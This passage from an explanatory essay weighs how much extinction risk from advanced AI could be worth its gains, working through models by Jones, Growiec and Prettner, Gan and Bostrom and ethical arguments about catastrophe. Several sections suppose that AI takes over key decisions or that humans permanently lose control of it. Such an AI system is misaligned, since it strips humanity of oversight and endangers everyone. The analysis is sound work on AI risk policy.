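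At that discount rate, a utility of 7 every year is worth 7/0.02, or 350, in total. Today's utility is 1 less than that. If consumption never grew, this shortfall would last forever and reduce the total by 1/0.02, or 50, so life without AI would be worth 300. But with 2 per cent growth, the shortfall shrinks by 2 per cent a year as people get richer. It then reduces the total by only 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, so life without AI is worth 325.

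Infinite consumption would remove the whole shortfall, but ordinary growth would have removed half of it anyway, so the ceiling falls from 50/350 (14.3 per cent) to 25/350 (7.1 per cent). With a curvature of 3, the ceiling is 2.6 per cent.

These ceilings are not much higher than the risks that fast but finite growth would justify. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, the remaining shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, so life with successful AI is worth 341.7 and the break-even risk is 4.9 per cent. Infinite wealth would justify only 2.2 percentage points more risk than 10 per cent growth.

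### When AI also lowers the death rate

Better medicine has a much larger effect. Jones supposes that successful AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years do not lose their value in the way that extra dollars do. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both affect whether people are alive. These are his break-even risks, with a curvature of 1.01 standing in for 1:

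| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, the longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk. If the curvature is 2 and AI halves the death rate without raising growth, the same arithmetic gives a break-even risk of about 26 per cent. On these assumptions, no universal income would justify a 10 per cent risk, but a doubling of life expectancy would. Bostrom builds a model on this idea, measuring both the gain and the loss in years of life.

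Jones also looks at what happens when people care more about the distant future. With a curvature of 2, he lowers the discount rate on life without AI from 2 to 0.55 per cent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the break-even risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

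The second result depends on events in the distant future. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate on life with AI to 0.05 per cent, so half of the value AI would create comes more than 1,380 years from now. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows half a percentage point faster each year. By that date it would be about 1,000 times as large as it would be without AI. Everyone alive today would face the 91 per cent risk, but most of the people who gain do not yet exist.

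Jones recognizes the concern about population growth and offers an example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although Jones notes that many would disagree.

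### A similar model that allows almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026. They study *transformative AI*, which could do every economically valuable task better than people can, and describe its possible results with four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
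- *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄ is the chance that its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The total probability of catastrophe is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. If all four are 50 per cent, it is about 19 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can become explosive only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. Both the catastrophe and the greatest abundance therefore require a takeover. If all four probabilities in their model are 50 per cent, the chance of abundance is 6 per cent, a third of the chance of catastrophe. There is a 75 per cent chance that neither happens.

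The break-even risk comes from comparing a world that grows at 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30 per cent. The results below use a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
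| 2 | 0.001% |

Their planner would still build the AI if extinction were certain, provided that extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This strange result comes from discounting. At 3 per cent a year, everything after 196 years makes up only 0.28 per cent of the value of a constant stream of utility. The Australian Treasury lecture gives a more vivid example of the same problem. At a 5 per cent discount rate, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years.

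If the danger instead keeps rising as people consume more, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 never builds the AI.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay for safety if AI were coming anyway. Even with a curvature of 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption would be growing by 30 per cent a year, this would set them back only about seven years.

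Most of the difference between Jones's results and a limit of 0.28 per cent comes from how much the two models assume a year of life is worth, rather than from the modest change in curvature. In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, life has no value when people consume only the minimum needed to survive. Their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, more than the central figures US agencies use for a person's entire remaining life.

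If we keep Growiec and Prettner's curvature, growth rates and discount rate but use Jones's value for a year of life, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure therefore depends on a very high value of life as well as on a curvature of 1.5.

### When people could reduce the risk first

A break-even calculation compares building AI with never building it, which leaves out the possibility of making it safer first. Even a risk low enough to accept can be worth spending a lot of money to reduce.

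Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and that it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. In his earlier model, with a utility curvature of 2, AI that raises growth to 10 per cent would be worth that risk. But he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of its income every year for ten years to reduce the risk, even if nobody cares about future generations.

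This assumes that money could remove half of the risk, and that spending a full year's income would achieve half of that reduction. When Jones varies his assumptions widely, the average is still above 8 per cent, although spending nothing is best if the risk is low and the spending does little good. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of national income in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

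Waiting is another option, but it delays the gains. The post that extends Jones's model considers a six-month pause before people use an AI that brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. It improves welfare only when the curvature is fairly low, and then only if people discount the future slowly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. People with higher curvature, who are more cautious, gain less from the pause, probably in part because they would run the AI for less time afterwards and so face less of the risk it reduces.

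Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a longer delay. An AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule from a later start. By then it has far more computing power, so it can keep to the schedule with a smaller share and use the rest for further safety research. In an illustrative scenario, this cuts the risk of permanently losing control to AI from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for two years, but over five years they lose only 13 per cent of the value of the company's services.

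Gan reports the risk and the cost to customers separately, so readers can apply their own curvature and value of life. Nearly all of them would prefer the delay to racing ahead. Whether to build the AI at all is harder to say. If losing control is as bad as extinction, an 8 per cent risk is still above Jones's 7.1 per cent ceiling for a curvature of 2, so wealth alone would not justify building it.

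### Who chooses the curvature

Economists usually estimate curvature from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates are above 1 but warn that nobody knows whether such choices show how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Someone who is comfortable risking a bad year for their savings might still object to a risk of extinction.

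In practice, the choice may fall to a few people. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner similarly include curvatures of 1 and below partly to represent political leaders and company heads who care unusually little about existential risk.

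The extinction risk a person should accept also depends on how much they already consume. Suppose that everyone has the utility function 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is annual consumption in units of $40,000, and ignore ordinary growth. Infinite wealth would then justify a risk of at most 57 per cent for someone who consumes $10,000 a year, 14 per cent for someone who consumes $40,000, and 1.4 per cent for someone who consumes $400,000, because people who consume less have more to gain. By this reckoning, the owners of AI companies should be among the least willing to risk extinction for higher consumption. If they are more willing than most people, their utility functions must have lower curvature, or they must think the risk is smaller or want something other than consumption.

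No single level of risk aversion suits everybody. If rich countries refuse a gamble that poorer people would reasonably accept, the poorer people lose a chance to escape poverty. But if AI kills everyone, the people who would have refused the gamble die too.

A developer who uses an expected-benefit calculation to defend exposing other people to the risk should therefore state which curvature and value of life the calculation assumes, and explain why those people should accept them. In Jones's full model, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a 10 per cent risk of extinction only if the curvature is below about 1.5, and even infinite consumption justifies it only if the curvature is below about 1.8. A developer who promises only income would have to defend a curvature that low. An opponent who cites Growiec and Prettner's results to argue that even a 0.3 per cent risk is too high would have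 to defend valuing a year of life at $17 million.

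## Longer life as the promised gain

In Jones's model, longer life could justify a risk of extinction that no amount of money would. Bostrom takes this idea much further in his February 2026 paper and makes probably the strongest case that gains people receive only in non-catastrophe worlds could be worth the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die each day, and most people now alive have only a few decades left. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse their ageing. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation.

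This argument is surprising coming from Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. That argument took an *impersonal* view, which gives weight to everyone who might live in the future. The new paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal analysis of when to build superintelligence for future work.

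### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

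Suppose that people must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it, and that launching it has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *p* must be below about 97 per cent.

This is the earlier break-even formula with years in place of utility. Success would add 1,360 years to the 40 that people already have, so *b* is 34 and the break-even risk is 34/35.

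Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years, in case ageing itself proves hard to treat. The break-even risk is then one third, or higher if success would also make each year of life better.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

By this measure, a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be worth taking if success added only four and a half years to the average life.

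### How much the later years count

The 97 per cent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, the 40 years they already expect are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years are worth about 33. The break-even risk then falls to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after success would be twice as good.

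People may also value extra years less when they already have many. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He allows for this by using a utility function with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This lowers the 72 per cent to about 61 per cent.

A curvature of 0.26 still implies a high tolerance for risk. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin flip, but would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many people would surely be more cautious. If someone already expects 40 more years, and no lifespan, however long, could be worth more than 1.25 times as much to them, their break-even risk would be at most 20 per cent.

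Bostrom discusses an extreme view of this kind, on which a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He thinks the view is tempting mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and decline, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but little evidence of how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

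### Launching now or later

People may be able to delay launching AI rather than launch it now or never. Safety research can reduce the extinction risk while they wait, although some of them will die before the launch.

Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Leaving discounting aside, his equations imply that people should keep waiting as long as the risk is above

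(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the limit below which people should launch at once is about 19 per cent. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, just enough to make up for the people who would die during the year. With a 10 per cent risk, people should therefore launch at once. If research instead halved the risk every year, the limit would be 3.4 per cent, and people facing the same 10 per cent risk should wait for about a year and a half.

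These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates, with and without discounting at 3 per cent:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% initial risk, no discounting | 20% initial risk, discounting | 50% initial risk, no discounting | 50% initial risk, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29 years |
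| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research is very fast, people don't need to wait long. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless they discount the future. Discounting favours delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people hope to gain, while the near-term years they could lose keep most of their value.

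Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. His slogan for pausing at that point is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the pause would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10.5 per cent in the first 16 months, but another five years would only bring it down to about 8 per cent. The best pause in that scenario is therefore 16 months.

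The "swift" part means accepting some extra risk. Suppose that such a system is ten years away, that launching it immediately would carry a 20 per cent risk, and that safety research lowers this risk by 5 per cent a year until then. In Bostrom's model, developers who keep to that timetable should pause for less than four months at the end and launch with a risk of about 8 per cent. If they could have the system right away, they should take it, pause for 16 months and launch with a risk of 10.5 per cent. This would add two percentage points of extinction risk but bring the launch forward by nine years. At the model's death rate, a fifth of the people now alive would die in those nine years.

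Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, move the work to less careful developers or armed forces, or turn into a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says such leads now last only a few months, so this kind of pause would probably be shorter than the 16 months his model often favours. He does not think the models are enough to support any particular policy.

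### A deal that kills 97 per cent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that superintelligence would kill. A commenter on LessWrong concluded from this that, if life expectancy is all that matters, people should accept a deal that kills 97 per cent of them today so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years.

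Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to about 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores both the diminishing value of extra years and how those years are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

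This is a fair defence of the 97 per cent figure, but the commenter could make the same objection to lower figures. In the version with 10 per cent yearly safety progress, people should launch once the risk falls to 19 per cent. Judged by life expectancy alone, that is no different from killing 19 per cent of people for the benefit of the rest. A company that launches a system it knows may kill everyone is also doing more than allowing technology to progress.

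### Children, projects and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper that people want more than years of good life. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Someone who considers only existing people should still take these wishes into account.

Bostrom answered that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but that they might want an earlier one for hers. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. But he accepted that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he had not done.

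That wish could change the answer a good deal. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at once is best in the model and gives a life expectancy of 1,260 years. Waiting six and a half years would lower life expectancy by about a tenth but cut the risk to 5 per cent. Someone who cared a lot about humanity's future might gladly make that trade.

Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simple model is open to this objection, since under it a 3 per cent chance of success is enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

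In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's recommendations reckless. He complains that Bostrom can disown them by saying he was only working out what follows from a person-affecting view, while politicians may take them literally. Kulveit had a similar worry, and Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way. But he defended the paper as an analysis of one part of ethics and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

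Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences Bostrom's model assumes. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question crazy and wouldn't accept even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, but a curvature estimated from ordinary medical choices doesn't refute it.

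### Who agrees to the operation

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. Kulveit complained that in Bostrom's version a social planner would decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyse a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but AI companies still lack the permission a surgeon gets from a patient. Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and thinks that developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

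Decision-makers may also have unusual reasons to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commentary on Bostrom's paper, adds that many Western politicians are old, which gives them an extra incentive to rush.

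### Whether the patient can wait

Bostrom's heart patient has only months to live, while the average person has 40 years, so the patient should spend far less time waiting for a better surgeon. The earlier patient has one year left without surgery and would have twelve if it succeeded. If surgeons were reducing the risk by 10 per cent a year, that patient should go ahead without waiting at any risk below 83 per cent. For the average person in Bostrom's model, the limit is 19 per cent.

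Even 19 per cent is probably too high, because the model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or slightly less than 0.8 per cent. Most people are not yet old, so most of their deaths will come later, and fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

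Using the actual death rate in the formula lowers the limit from 19 to about 6 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, people should then wait, whereas Bostrom's figures favour an immediate launch. If success would also make each year of life twice as good, and people discount the future at 3 per cent, the limit is about 16 per cent, which again favours launching at once. The case for an immediate launch at a 10 per cent risk therefore cannot rest only on the number of people who die each day.

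The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that a small group might gain control of superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom, by contrast, mentions that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. Either possibility could change how much risk is worth taking.

### The young and the old

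The trade-off also differs from person to person. By the same formula, and with the risk again falling by 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch at any risk below 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. Leaving aside any improvement in quality of life, they lose nothing by waiting another year, so they should want to wait as long as the risk keeps falling and they remain young.

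Bostrom recognizes this conflict. He says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, and some will not live long enough to benefit from a later and safer launch, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would favour an earlier launch.

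However, this argument identifies the worst off by their prospects before the launch. If the launch killed everyone, the youngest children would have had the shortest lives. An 80-year-old would lose perhaps ten years, while a five-year-old would lose almost a whole life.

Ordinary surgery does not create this conflict, because a surgeon can operate on a grandmother today and let her grandson wait for a safer procedure or never have surgery. Superintelligence would affect everyone at the same time, so individuals could not choose to wait or opt out.

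### A safer treatment

A patient should also ask whether a less dangerous treatment could work. Yudkowsky suggests that ordinary research and narrowly focused AI could produce many of the cures. If they did, people could expect to live longer anyway and would lose less by delaying more dangerous AI.

Suppose such research raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 200. The simple break-even risk would fall only from 97 to 86 per cent, since 1,400 years is still much longer than 200. But if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the risk limit for launching would drop from 19 to about 4 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a safer treatment would matter.

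Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it. But he notes that progress has been slow so far. He is also doubtful about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is some chance existing technology already preserves people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

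One commenter complained that Bostrom works out what would follow from a breakthrough in longevity medicine without estimating how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission matters because someone who thinks a breakthrough is likely in the next 20 years should be much less willing to risk extinction now, even if they care only about their own lifespan.

### Forty lost years

Despite these problems, Bostrom's model supports the claim that AI's gains could outweigh a risk of extinction. It measures both the gain and the loss in years of life, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a life is worth. If the only choice were to launch now or never, a 10 per cent risk of losing 40 years could be well worth taking for a 90 per cent chance of 1,400 years.

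Longer life would not compensate people if the launch killed them. If success brought 14,000 years of life instead of 1,400, life expectancy would rise from 1,260 to 12,600 years, but people in the catastrophe worlds would still lose 40 years each.

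## A chance that everyone dies compared with a certainty that some die

Jones's and Bostrom's models treat a 10 per cent risk of extinction like the certain death of a random 10 per cent of people, because each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying either way. Jones suggests that the common instinct against this equivalence could lower the maximum acceptable extinction risk.

### Three ways to lose 100 people out of 1,000

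Suppose humanity consists of 1,000 people, each with a 10 per cent chance of dying. A machine might pick exactly 100 of them at random and kill them. Each person might instead face an independent 10 per cent risk. Or everyone might share a single 10 per cent risk, so that either all of them die or none do.

| | Expected deaths | Likely outcomes | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 | exactly 100 deaths | none |
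| Separate risks | 100 | usually between 80 and 120 deaths | practically none |
| Shared risk | 100 | no deaths or 1,000 | 10% |

If life has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the total expected utility is 900 in every row. If AI makes survivors' lives 50% better, the total is 1,350 in every row.

Economists call one risk *more catastrophic* than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread of outcomes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) prove in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that increasing the correlation between two people's risks, without changing either person's own risk, makes the overall risk more catastrophic. If two people face independent 10 per cent risks of death, the chance that both die is 1 per cent. If their risk comes from a single event that would kill both, the chance is 10 per cent.

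A more catastrophic risk is not necessarily worse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die; otherwise, they all live. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together. The US President and Vice President, however, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both.

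Surveys mostly find that people accept the more catastrophic risk. In one that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 67 per cent of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate London Underground accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 per cent thought the opposite. But the wording can matter a lot. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to an imaginary disease that threatened 600 lives. When the options were 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. When the question described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome.

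Most of these surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Even the largest disaster in any of them, with 200 million deaths, would leave most of humanity alive. So the instinct Jones mentions may depend less on the number of deaths than on what would be lost if nobody survived.

### When a gamble is better for everyone in prospect

According to the *ex ante Pareto principle*, a gamble that gives each person better prospects is better overall. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who follows this principle and maximizes expected value must judge outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the weights are equal, the planner must consider the lottery and the shared risk equally good. One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject the principle.

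*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives a case against the ex ante Pareto principle. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them with one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, a utility of 0.8. The second would give one child perfect sight, a utility of 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each child has an even chance of perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for both, and the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

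But suppose Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that since she would make the same choice whatever she learned, she should make it now.

The same reasoning counts against the lottery. Suppose an official would refuse to kill 100 named people to make the other 900 50% better off. The official would refuse whichever names were drawn, and so should refuse the lottery before the draw. This is close to Broome's objection about the names in the sealed box.

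Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't count against the shared risk that everyone dies. An official who learned that AI was safe would build it, and one who learned that it would kill everyone would not, so the official's choice depends on what they learn. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument "implies nothing" about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

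A dislike of inequality can favour risking extinction. Fleurbaey has proposed judging each outcome by its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose we find this level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. If 900 people have a utility of 1 and 100 are dead, with a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.9 but the equally distributed equivalent is only 0.81. If there is instead a 10% chance that all 1,000 die, everyone is equally well off in either outcome, so the expected equally distributed equivalent is still 0.9.

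*Prioritarians* instead give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off. With the same square roots, these are the smallest gains to survivors that would make each gamble worthwhile, where existing life is worth 1:

| Way of judging outcomes | Shared 10% risk of extinction | Certain death of a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0.11 | 0.11 |
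| Prioritarian, judged ex post | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Prioritarians demand a larger gain before they will accept a risk of extinction, but they demand just as large a gain before they will accept a lottery in which some people are certain to die. Under Fleurbaey's measure, the gain must be about twice as large for the lottery as for the extinction risk, which is the reverse of the instinct Jones describes.

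Some measures treat deaths as worse when people die together. Rheinberger and Treich discuss one by Bommier and Zuber, but point out a drawback of any measure sensitive to catastrophe. Under such a measure, whether a policy is good can depend on the welfare of people it does not affect.

### Spreading risk equally

A wish to share risks fairly seems to lead to the same awkward result. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) shows that, under certain assumptions, a planner who prefers equal risks must also be willing to gamble with the number of deaths.

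Suppose that one of two workers is certain to die and the other is safe. The planner could instead give each a separate 50 per cent risk. There would then be a 25 per cent chance that neither dies, a 50 per cent chance that one does and a 25 per cent chance that both do. Let *f*(*n*) be the value the planner gives to an outcome with *n* deaths. The planner prefers the equal risks only if

¼*f*(0) + ½*f*(1) + ¼*f*(2) > *f*(1), which is the same as ½*f*(0) + ½*f*(2) > *f*(1).

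So the planner must prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. If the planner wants to equalize risks in this way however many other people are dying, the same preference holds at every step from 0 deaths to 1,000. The planner must therefore prefer a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths to 100 certain deaths.

An early survey suggested that most people do not share this preference. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified member of a group with separate risks to every member, where the expected number of deaths was the same. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death. But in a later study, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

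Keeney's result also depends on the risks being independent. The planner could toss a coin to decide which worker dies. Each would then have a 50 per cent risk, and there would still be exactly one death. Many people would think this fairer than choosing a victim, but Keeney's planner must be indifferent between the two, because *f* depends only on the number of deaths and both methods kill one person.

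Someone who prefers the coin toss therefore needs a measure that also counts each person's chances. They can then favour equal risks without favouring a gamble on catastrophe. Everyone faces the same 10 per cent risk in all three rows of the table for 1,000 people, so fairness in sharing the risk is no reason to prefer a chance of extinction to the lottery.

### What only extinction destroys

If the lottery kills 100 people, the other 900 can have children and humanity can recover, whereas if everyone dies there are no later generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last for another 100 generations of 1,000 people each. A 10 per cent risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 10,000 future lives, as well as 100 deaths. Even if preventing a future person's existence is only 1 per cent as bad as killing someone now alive, counting those lost future lives doubles the expected loss.

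Future people would also share in AI's gains. If AI would make every present and future life 50% better, the break-even risk would be one third, regardless of how many future people we counted. But later generations might get much of this gain anyway, from ordinary growth or safer AI, in which case the gamble would risk their existence for little gain. This is why giving more weight to the distant future lowered the acceptable risk in Jones's model when AI brought only wealth.

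Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policies on the loss of future generations. Many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. Counting future people fully could also lead a government to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. If the 100,000 future people in the example counted fully, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1,000 lives, which is the number of people alive in the example.

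Shulman and Thornley would base the case for preventing catastrophes on the interests of people now alive. Drawing mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 per cent. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on prevention, even if future generations don't matter.

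This is a good case for spending money on safety, but it does not explain why extinction is worse than the lottery. Rheinberger and Treich point out that standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two alike, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley allow governments to pay for some protection of the distant future, such as refuges to help civilization recover, if present citizens are willing to fund it. Their objection about extreme costs applies mainly to people who give future generations overwhelming weight. Someone who gives them a little weight can avoid that objection, but must then say how much weight to give.

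People now alive may also care about things that depend on humanity's survival. A scientist who dies in the lottery can hope that colleagues will finish the work, and a parent can hope that their children will live. Extinction would prevent either outcome. Jones's equivalence assumes that death has the same utility in both cases, but many people might think it worse to die along with everyone else.

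Grief, however, makes the lottery worse, as it did for Schelling's family. Suppose grief lowers each lottery survivor's utility by *g*, and dying in an extinction is worse by *h* than dying while humanity goes on. Before any gains from AI, each person's expected utility is 0.9 × (1 − *g*) with the lottery and 0.9 − 0.1*h* with the shared risk. The shared risk is worse only if *h* is more than nine times *g*, because each person is nine times as likely to survive the lottery and grieve as to die in an extinction. If *g* is 0.02, for example, *h* must be more than 0.18.

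So for someone who cares enough about humanity's survival, risking extinction is worse than the lottery even by their own expected utility. They can believe this without rejecting the ex ante Pareto principle or giving any weight to people who do not yet exist. This seems to be the strongest case for treating extinction as worse, although nobody knows how large *h* is for most people.

### Agreeing to the same gamble for incompatible reasons

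All these examples assume that everyone accepts the same 10 per cent figure, but people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe and about what kind of future they want. They might still all agree to build AI, and under the ex ante Pareto principle their agreement would be enough to justify building it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. At least one group must be wrong about what the bridge will do. Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* and thinks it gives an outside organization no reason to fund the bridge.

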